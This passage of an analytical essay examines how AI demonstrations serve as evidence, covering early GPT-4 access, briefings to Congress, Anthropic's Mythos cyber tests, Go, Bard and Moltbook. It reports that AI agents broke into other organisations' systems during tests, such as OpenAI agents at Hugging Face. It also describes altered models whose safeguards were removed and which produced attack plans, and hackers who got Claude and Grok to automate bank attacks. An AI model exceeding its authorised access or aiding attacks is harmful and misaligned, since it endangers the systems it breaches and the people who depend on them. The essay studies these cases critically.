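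Outside experts couldn't repeat the experiment, as they usually can when they disagree about a result, because the team had used an early GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If an outsider got a worse unicorn from the public model, Microsoft could attribute it to the extra training. If she got a better one, she still wouldn't know how the early version had behaved. OpenAI could have solved this by keeping a copy of the early model for a few independent researchers.

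The public model at least let people test the general picture, which proved partly right. GPT-4 scored 24 out of 40 on the university exam in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, about the same as the average student and 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5. This was notable for a general-purpose program, but far from superhuman. The graders knew which answers came from the model, so the exact score is only an estimate.

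In a January 2024 conversation with Gates, quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, Altman said that GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways". He added that if someone asked it most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers would probably be pretty good, but the model couldn't always identify which one. This gap between the best of many answers and an ordinary one may explain how careful people could see brilliant answers in private while ordinary users found the system less reliable.

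### How early access selects the witnesses

Before March 2023, only people who had been invited to see GPT-4 could describe it. Lee said he was "pulled into the tent" when he joined the secret project. He chose a small group of Microsoft researchers to join him, starting with Bubeck. He tried GPT-4 on the medical licensing exam and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages, but he was allowed to show it to few people, so he sent it to Gates and Bubeck. He also co-wrote a book about GPT-4 in medicine while the model was still secret, and later admitted that "we didn't know what we were talking about".

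Many of the people given private showings had a stake in OpenAI's success. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company by the time of the "Sparks" paper. Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original funders and a member of its board, was already asking GPT-4 for light-bulb jokes in July 2022, according to his article for the investment firm Greylock. Khan's organisation, a non-profit, also had something to gain. When OpenAI asked for his biology questions, he asked what Khan Academy would get in return, and OpenAI said it might give them access to the model. About 40 of his staff signed non-disclosure agreements and began building a tutoring program on GPT-4.

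Khan explains that OpenAI expected GPT-4 to unnerve the public and wanted to launch it with a few trusted partners who could show socially useful applications. These partners also gave OpenAI useful criticism. Khan's team reported errors in mathematics, and Gizmodo recounts that OpenAI traced them to badly labelled training data and fixed the problem. Partners who use a model for months can find faults that guests at a dinner demonstration would miss.

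Still, a partner chosen to show a product at its best is a poor substitute for a critic. Sap and Ringer had to respond to other people's descriptions of a model they couldn't use, and most people who could use it had agreed to keep quiet until OpenAI was ready. The first detailed testimony therefore came from people OpenAI or Microsoft had picked, at a time that suited both companies.

The witnesses' sincerity doesn't remove this bias. Gates and Bubeck had been doubtful, and their surprise seems genuine. But suppose a company shows a mediocre model to ten doubters, each of whom has a 20 per cent chance of being won over. There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be, and that person will have a good story to tell. The others may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or may see no reason to announce that they remain unconvinced. To judge how much a convert's testimony is worth,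 the public would need to know how many people saw the model and what the rest thought.

A private invitation is less of a problem once the public can use the product. In August 2025, a week after GPT-5 came out to a hostile reception from some users, OpenAI invited reporters to an on-the-record dinner with Altman and other executives. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* opens by disclosing that the columnist's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI chose the guests, as it had in 2022, but it no longer controlled who could use the model. The columnist judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, and readers with access to ChatGPT could try GPT-5 themselves and disagree.

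## Demonstrations to lawmakers and officials

While OpenAI was giving selected partners early access to GPT-4, Sam Altman showed the company's products to people who might regulate it. By June 2023, he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He demonstrated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol. In January, he previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress held by the Aspen Institute, a think tank. The two breakfasts may have been the same event.

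### Altman's dinner at the Capitol

On 15 May 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol for Altman and about 60 members of the House of Representatives. For two and a half hours Altman answered questions and typed requests into ChatGPT in front of a big screen. He asked it for a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then for a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu found the answers convincing, and the audience chuckled and raised their eyebrows. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes another person in the room, who described the members as "riveted".

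The guests were well qualified to judge these answers because they work with bills and speeches. But a bill to name a post office is short and formulaic, so Altman had picked an easy task. The answers showed that ChatGPT could help a congressional office with routine writing, but they didn't help members judge how many jobs it might replace or whether it could mislead voters, which they might have to legislate on.

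Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee the next morning, and the senators were unusually friendly. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics, told Fung it was very bad that the head of a company facing regulation could present "a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the friendly hearing showed how effective intimate events like the dinner had been. She also criticised technology executives for encouraging the belief that AI is too hard for Congress to understand, which she said shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits.

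The dinner can't explain much of the senators' warmth, because the guests came from the House. Altman had also met some senators privately, but Fung attributes his reception mainly to his calls for regulation and to OpenAI not yet having had a serious mishap. West's wider criticism applies to private events in general, because lawmakers hear the company's answers without a critic there to challenge them, and the public can't learn which questions they failed to ask. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a similar point when she told The New York Times that Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder". She thought the licensing rules he proposed could favour established companies like his own.

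Anyone could use ChatGPT, so a member who had doubts could test it at home on a harder task than the post office example. Lawmakers who saw Anthropic's most powerful model three years later couldn't test it themselves afterwards.

### Mythos and the bank chiefs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it wouldn't release the model generally. The company was worried about how well Mythos could find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and write exploits (working methods of using those flaws). It claimed that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave access to between 40 and 50 organisations, depending on the report, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models.

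Anthropic's evidence included specific software flaws that Mythos had found. iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video. An article reposted on SoylentNews quotes Anthropic's description of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These discoveries are good evidence that Mythos can find such flaws, because the people who maintain the software can check them, but they don't show how much expert help Mythos needed.

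Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank that Anthropic had named as having access to Mythos, couldn't attend.

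Accounts of this meeting describe a warning rather than a demonstration. Bloomberg notes that none of Anthropic's published examples was specific to financial institutions. The closest was a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Officials therefore had to infer the danger to banks from what the model had done to other software. This was reasonable. Experts told iTnews that banks run decades-old programs alongside new ones and buy many of their systems from the same few suppliers, so one flaw could affect many banks.

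It is less clear how much the officials knew independently. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reports that, according to a Reuters source, Anthropic had briefed senior members of the government before the announcement. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent's concern came partly from threats to payment rails, the systems through which banks send money. If the officials were mainly passing on what Anthropic had told them, their rank made the warning more urgent but added no evidence. A bank executive who heard it from the company, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve might then have treated them as three independent sources, even though the information came mainly from Anthropic.

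The Federal Reserve couldn't have checked the claims on its own systems because it didn't have the model. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a July CNBC report, says the central bank lacked access for at least three months after the meeting. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for Mythos and other advanced models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC couldn't establish whether the Federal Reserve had since obtained the model.

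### The live demonstration in May

On 13 May Anthropic executives gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, led the session with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy. A committee aide who attended told Government Executive that members saw how AI "can identify and reason through software vulnerabilities", and that it was one of the first live demonstrations to Congress (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*).

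Some of the lawmakers who most needed to see the briefing missed it. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the absentees included the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both the chairman and the senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee. One of them, Delia Ramirez, was due to get a summary from staff. These members had to rely on a second-hand description of an event that the company had arranged for effect.

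The aide said the demonstration reinforced how urgently federal agencies needed access to the best American models, so they could find and fix flaws before an enemy used them. Members also discussed how to keep advanced computer chips from China and asked whether the government's cyber defenders were using Mythos. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, reportedly didn't have full access to the model.

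Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, later described a demonstration in which the model emptied a bank's accounts. Neither Government Executive nor CyberScoop mentions a bank or reports what software Mythos examined, so their coverage doesn't establish whether the bank was real or simulated. It was very probably simulated, since emptying real accounts would have been a serious crime. A mock bank is a support fake in Newell's sense, and there is nothing wrong with using one if the audience knows it isn't real.

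The demonstration's value as evidence depends on how it was built. The theft would be alarming if Anthropic's staff copied the software and defences of a working bank, but if they left a known flaw in an unguarded system, it would show only that Mythos can exploit such a flaw. Garbarino would need to know which of these he saw, whether the model started inside the bank's network, and how often it had failed in rehearsal. People who only hear that an AI emptied a bank's accounts may not realise they should ask about these details.

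Another account of Mythos shows how much retelling can change a claim. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A US official then told the Associated Press (Finley, 2026) that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

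Finding a weakness in a system is quite different from breaking into it. The official's version is more precise and probably nearer the truth, but the official was anonymous, and a government has reasons to play down weaknesses in its secret systems. The National Security Agency declined to comment. The public has two incompatible descriptions of an important test, and no figures for how many systems the testers tried or how many Mythos got into.

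### The AI Security Institute's tests

The best public measurements came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which it published in April, found that the model was a step up from earlier ones at a time when models were already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

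AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* reports that human professionals would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

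In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before either.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. By the usual statistical standard, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with one from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by luck about 18 per cent of the time. The doubling on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more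 likely.

As with the founders' 20-step agent, a small change in reliability at each step can greatly change how often a model completes a long attack. Assuming all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and one failure ends the attack, a model that gets each step right 96.3 per cent of the time will finish about 3 in 10 attempts, because 0.963^32 is 0.30. At 98.4 per cent per step, it will finish about 6 in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a model can go from never finishing such an attack to finishing it regularly within a few months.

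The April version had a 30 per cent chance of success each time it attacked The Last Ones. If Anthropic had shown lawmakers a single attempt, it would probably have failed, and they might have been reassured. But an attacker who can try five times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for him, and the test differs most from a real attack on this point. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. In a real bank, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm and lead staff to shut the attacker out. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit,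 adds that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, which is what the bank chiefs would have wanted to know.

AISI also estimated in November 2025 that models' abilities at cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but it wasn't clear whether the pace had changed or the models had made a single jump.

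Independent testers still depend on developers for access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI couldn't test Mythos 5.1, the September version, before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 that month, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would, but not Mythos 5.1. Deciding who may test a model gives a company some of the same control over the evidence as deciding what to demonstrate.

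### Sceptics and their critics

Many security specialists thought officials were overreacting to Mythos. In June more than 100 of them, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites a related argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe.

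If other models are as good as Mythos, there is less reason to restrict one company's product. But a criminal is also more likely to get hold of such a model, so the banks have more reason to worry. Bessent and Powell had warned the banks about similar models as well as Mythos. The letter is therefore a good argument against the restrictions but not against the April meeting.

The lack of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence against the warning than it seems, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and developers try to stop their public models from helping with attacks. In July Todd Hemmen, an FBI official, said that the bureau hadn't seen such attacks "operationalized at scale" but expected them, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. Holmes later reported a case in which hackers had used Claude and xAI's Grok to automate attacks on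 banks, in *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work*. This case supports the general warning, but not the claim that such attacks required Mythos.

Other critics objected to the way Anthropic presented its findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk seriously, thought the company was "mixing valid points and helpful analysis with overstatement and hype". In mid-April, the article on SoylentNews complained that nobody outside Anthropic was yet known to have had unrestricted access. AISI's results partly answered this by confirming that Mythos was better at attacking networks than earlier models, but they didn't confirm that it could get into a well-defended one. Officials would have been wrong to ignore the warning or to conclude that every bank was in imminent danger.

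### Demonstrations meant to warn

In April 2026, a few weeks before the Mythos demonstration, the same House committee attended a briefing on AI models without safeguards. Developers normally train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can trick some models into answering or alter a copy so that it no longer refuses. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency retelling a Politico report, says the committee held the closed briefing with a counter-terrorism research centre. The presenters asked a normal model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The normal model refused, and the altered one gave detailed instructions.

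Garbarino asked how someone could kidnap a member of Congress, and said the model gave methods, places and times in less than three seconds. August Pfluger, another Republican, spent a short time typing in questions and afterwards told reporters that what he had seen was "very scary".

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the presenters showed members how such tools could help with a school shooting or a bombing, and doesn't mention the celebration or the kidnapping. Mediafax says members could test the models themselves. Still, the two accounts probably describe the same session, because both concern the same committee and the same kind of model, and both quote Pfluger expressing alarm. Each reporter may have chosen the most striking examples from a longer list.

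In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff classified briefings on new cyber models. These two briefings were separate from the session on models without safeguards, according to Axios. A reader who confused them with that session could easily believe that Anthropic had shown Congress a version of Mythos that helps with bombings.

Comparing the two models was a good way to show what safeguards do. It proved that a model's refusal can depend on a layer that someone else can remove. It didn't show that the dangerous answers were correct, or more useful than what a determined person could find without AI. Lawmakers can't judge whether an attack plan would work, and nobody could responsibly test it. The three-second reply is even weaker evidence, since a model can produce a useless plan just as quickly.

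The presenters' main point, however, didn't depend on the model giving good answers every time. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that most of what he saw was "readily off the shelf and easy to access". If anyone can get a model that doesn't refuse, even reliable refusals by the safest commercial model offer limited protection.

The two demonstrations led people on the same committee to stress different remedies. Pfluger said that "guardrails need to be attached" after watching the unguarded models, while the committee aide said after watching Mythos that federal agencies needed to be able to use such models. The two views are compatible, but each followed naturally from what the presenters had chosen to show.

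### What changed in law and policy

Ogles missed the live demonstration, but he promised in May to hold a hearing related to Mythos and held it on 4 June. The hearing is the clearest official step that followed from the committee's briefings. The demonstration was only one influence among several, since Ogles said in his opening statement that the committee had held months of round tables, hearings and briefings (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

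Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of new models, and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access. The order came less than three weeks after the demonstration to the House committee, but there is no good evidence that the demonstration led to the order. The White House had its own contacts with Anthropic, and Bessent had been worried about the banks since at least April. Bessent defended the order to Warner as "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop.

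The administration then took a much harsher step. About ten days after the order, it told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the possible security issue didn't justify the measure. The administration later lifted all the restrictions.

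Bank supervision apparently didn't change. In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that Bessent and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access. They were still pursuing a rule, proposed in October 2025, under which bank examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause material financial harm, not if it merely could. Warren thought examiners would struggle to prove this about a flaw nobody had yet exploited. She opposes the administration's banking policy generally, but she identified a real gap between the urgency of the April meeting and what regulators then required of banks.

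Congress became more active after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A House bill unveiled that month would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In November, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety. They cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's admission that its models had got into other organisations' systems, but no demonstration (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

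An accidental break-in may persuade lawmakers more easily than a demonstration because nobody can accuse the developer of staging it to look impressive, but it still happens under particular conditions. At a hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, attributed the break-ins to human decisions about how to set up and supervise the tests (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Chilson and METR had both pointed out that companies deliberately lowered some of their safeguards during testing. The incidents show what the agents could do under those conditions, so lawmakers have to ask about the conditions as they would after a demonstration.

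By then three House members had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and follow safety plans, with civil penalties for violations. Other lawmakers were preparing bills to give the government and independent experts more access to models for testing. Democrats promised investigations from January, after a midterm election in which opposition to AI had been prominent. Eric Burlison, a Republican, first wanted to find out where existing laws were inadequate. He also doubted that a rule that took Congress two or three years to write would still fit the technology when it took effect.

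## Public showcases and their effect on markets, funding and forecasts

A public showcase leaves a better record than a closed briefing, which outsiders usually know only through what a few participants choose to repeat. After a showcase, anyone can look up the press forecasts, the share price and the government grants, but it is still hard to tell which of these would have changed anyway.

### The Georgetown–IBM translations

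At its New York headquarters on 7 January 1954, IBM showed scientists, officials and journalists a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds.

The idea for the Georgetown-IBM experiment came from Léon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a small experiment, with a program of six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries that counted word stems and endings separately.

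One rule chose between two meanings of the stem "ugl-", "coal" and "angle". The stem's dictionary entry carried a code that made the program check the ending and print "angle" for "-a" or "coal" for "-ya". Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out. The program never looked far beyond the neighbouring words, and no entry had more than two translations.

Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose sentences that these rules could handle. Most were about chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated other sentences of the same form. But a dozen or more sentences were on general subjects, including one about a military court and a sergeant, and Hutchins concludes that the researchers designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for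 these. Dostert and Garvin used no questions, negatives or sentences with several clauses. They also mostly avoided "the" and "a", which a translator has to add because Russian has no articles.

Journalists then made their own selection. In a longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins found only 12 of the sentences in reports from the time. Reporters preferred the general ones, which were more interesting to read than statements about saltpetre. Newspaper readers therefore saw mainly the translations that were the worst guide to what the program could do with new text.

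IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release that many reporters copied, included Dostert's prediction that in five years, "perhaps three", computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. It also included sensible warnings from Dostert, who called the system a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

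Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. He added that its memory could hold about a million five-letter words, while the largest Webster's dictionary had 600,000 entries. This comparison made vocabulary look like the main obstacle, and one that IBM had nearly overcome. But a bigger dictionary also contains more words with several meanings, and the program could choose between only two meanings for any word. Dostert thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

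The forecasts were wrong. Results over the next ten years were disappointing, and Georgetown's own researchers abandoned the 1954 method after studying it for a few months.

The demonstration's effect on funding is unclear. In his longer account, Hutchins calls money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) the demonstration's "immediate result". The dates in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the 1966 ALPAC report on the field, don't support "immediate". Georgetown's first grant, $100,000 including $65,000 from the CIA, is dated 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $18,700 in October 1954, but it had appointed a researcher to study machine translation in 1951 and hosted the 1952 conference, so it might well have received the money anyway.

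Hutchins reports that the 1956 grant seemed at the time to be a response to Soviet interest. The demonstration may have helped create that interest. Dmitry Panov, who later directed Soviet work on machine translation, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system, and his institute had a prototype ready by early 1956. Dostert was a good friend of the CIA's director, which may also have helped Georgetown get funding. Georgetown eventually received about $1.7 million, and the American government had spent about $20 million on the whole field by 1965. We can't tell from the list of grants how much of this the government would have spent without the demonstration.

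### AlphaGo in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea. Although DeepMind could decide when its program was ready, the match was much closer to an evaluation than to an ordinary demo. DeepMind could not choose Lee's moves. The rules of Go decided who won, and the public saw every game, so DeepMind could not hide a defeat.

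Top professionals had been confident of an overwhelming human victory, according to Lynn, who wrote when AlphaGo led the match 2–0. Lee had expected to win 5–0, according to HeraldK's editorial *Reality check*, but he lost 4–1.

Five games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally good and the games independent, AlphaGo would still have had a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four. The result was much stronger evidence against the professionals' predictions. If Lee had been 90 per cent likely to win each game, AlphaGo would have won four or more only about once in 2,200 matches.

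South Korean President Park Geun-hye quickly announced plans to invest about $860 million in AI by 2020, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. She called the country "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* also describes the science ministry's new AI strategy as a response to the public attention.

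Park's statement is unusually direct evidence, since politicians rarely name a single event as the reason for a policy. But the match probably explains the timing of the announcement better than the amount. A government that already wanted to support its technology companies would have found the match a convenient time to announce funding, and the $860 million may include money it would have spent anyway. To estimate the match's effect on funding, a researcher would have to compare the plan with the ministry's earlier budget proposals.

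The evidence on public opinion is mostly anecdotal. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI, and a Go correspondent who said many people drank alcohol on the night of a defeat. The HeraldK editorial described fear for jobs as widespread but excessive, and welcomed the match for showing Koreans how far behind they were in AI.

A survey can show how an event changed public opinion only if it asks the same people, or similar ones, before and after. In the week AlphaGo's match ended, the British Science Association published a survey in which 60 per cent of the public feared that AI would take over jobs and 36 per cent feared that it would destroy humanity. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) discusses the match and the survey together. The survey does not show that people were reacting to AlphaGo, because it covered Britain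 and had no earlier figures for comparison.

Chinese developers took up the challenge within weeks, as Fortune reported on 31 March in *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016). A 2019 comparison by Curran, Sun and Hong, cited in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that Chinese media portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening more often than American media did. Neither fact establishes that the match changed Chinese government policy, but the press comparison does show that people in different countries can hear quite different accounts of what the same games mean.

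### Bard and the $100 billion

Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. In a promotional video, Bard suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them in 2004.

Reuters was the first to point out the error. According to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023), shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.68 per cent on the Wednesday, from $107.64 at the previous day's close to $99.37. They opened at $102.05 and fell as low as $98.04 during the day. The fall took more than $100 billion off the company's value.

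In their Reuters report, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall in Alphabet's share price to both Bard's wrong answer and a company event that "failed to dazzle". Both increased an existing worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Many people remember the fall as the result of the wrong answer alone, which is how Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, had already described it by the same afternoon.

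Economists usually study such cases by estimating how much the share price would have moved without the news. If Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the market, and the market had dropped 1 per cent that day, news about the company would have to account for the other 6.7 points. This method can remove the effect of the wider market, but it can't separate the effect of a factual error from that of a dull event when investors hear about both at nearly the same time.

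Minute-by-minute trading data might help, but about two-thirds of the day's fall had already happened when the market opened. A researcher would have to know exactly when each piece of news reached investors and how they traded before the opening. Even then, some investors may have sold because others were selling, on a day when trading volume was nearly three times its recent average.

It is also unclear what the investors had changed their minds about, because a share price reflects beliefs about both the technology and who will profit from it. An investor who sold because she thought Microsoft's chatbot would take Google's customers may have become more impressed with AI. Google had made the video itself and could have replaced the answer, so the mistake was better evidence of haste than of how often Bard was wrong.

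According to Coulter and Bensinger, the shares had risen 15 per cent since the start of the year, so even after that Wednesday's fall they were still up about 6 per cent.

### Moltbook and its human users

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language.

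Li (2026) collects some of the reactions in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who once led Tesla's AI work, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, with "takeoff" meaning a sudden acceleration in AI progress. One cryptocurrency associated with the excitement rose by 1,800 per cent.

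Moltbook's audience treated it as a demonstration of a particular model, though nobody had arranged it as one. People saw a few striking screenshots from a site that was soon receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, and they assumed that the agents had written the posts without being told to.

That assumption soon looked doubtful. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent they liked. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

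Li then tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Most agents ran on software that woke them at fixed intervals, usually of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps giving it instructions should not. For each agent, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

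A value of 0 means perfectly regular posting. Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had attracted the most attention, including the new religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

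A security breach provided a partial check. The site shut down for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

This supports Li's method, but the shutdown could also have distorted the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours but has one 48-hour gap among its 51 gaps would have a coefficient of variation of 1.25, so it would count as human-influenced although nobody intervened. The calculation has to leave out the shutdown to avoid this mistake. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and details of the owners' accounts, also had no significant association with irregular timing. Li argues that they measure different kinds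 of influence, but they still don't confirm the classification. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

An owner can influence a post by writing it himself, asking his agent for a manifesto, or giving the agent a dramatic personality and leaving it alone. In the last two cases the model still writes the text, so the fluency is its own. But a manifesto written on request is not evidence that agents become hostile to people when left to themselves, which was the alarming possibility.

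Other researchers studied how the agents interacted. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and more than a third of messages were exact copies of popular templates. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the agents hardly ever argued, and much of their behaviour shifted overnight when the site changed the instructions they had to follow.

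*MoltNet* (2026) is less dismissive. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, picked up the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. These may be effects of agents reading each other's posts, but the increase in posting could also come from owners who were pleased with a popular post and told their agents to write more.

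Li still thought something new had happened, because no earlier experiment had let agents read and answer each other on such a scale. Karpathy's expertise could help him judge the quality of the writing, but he would have needed the site's records to find out who had asked for it.

### Separating the effect from everything else

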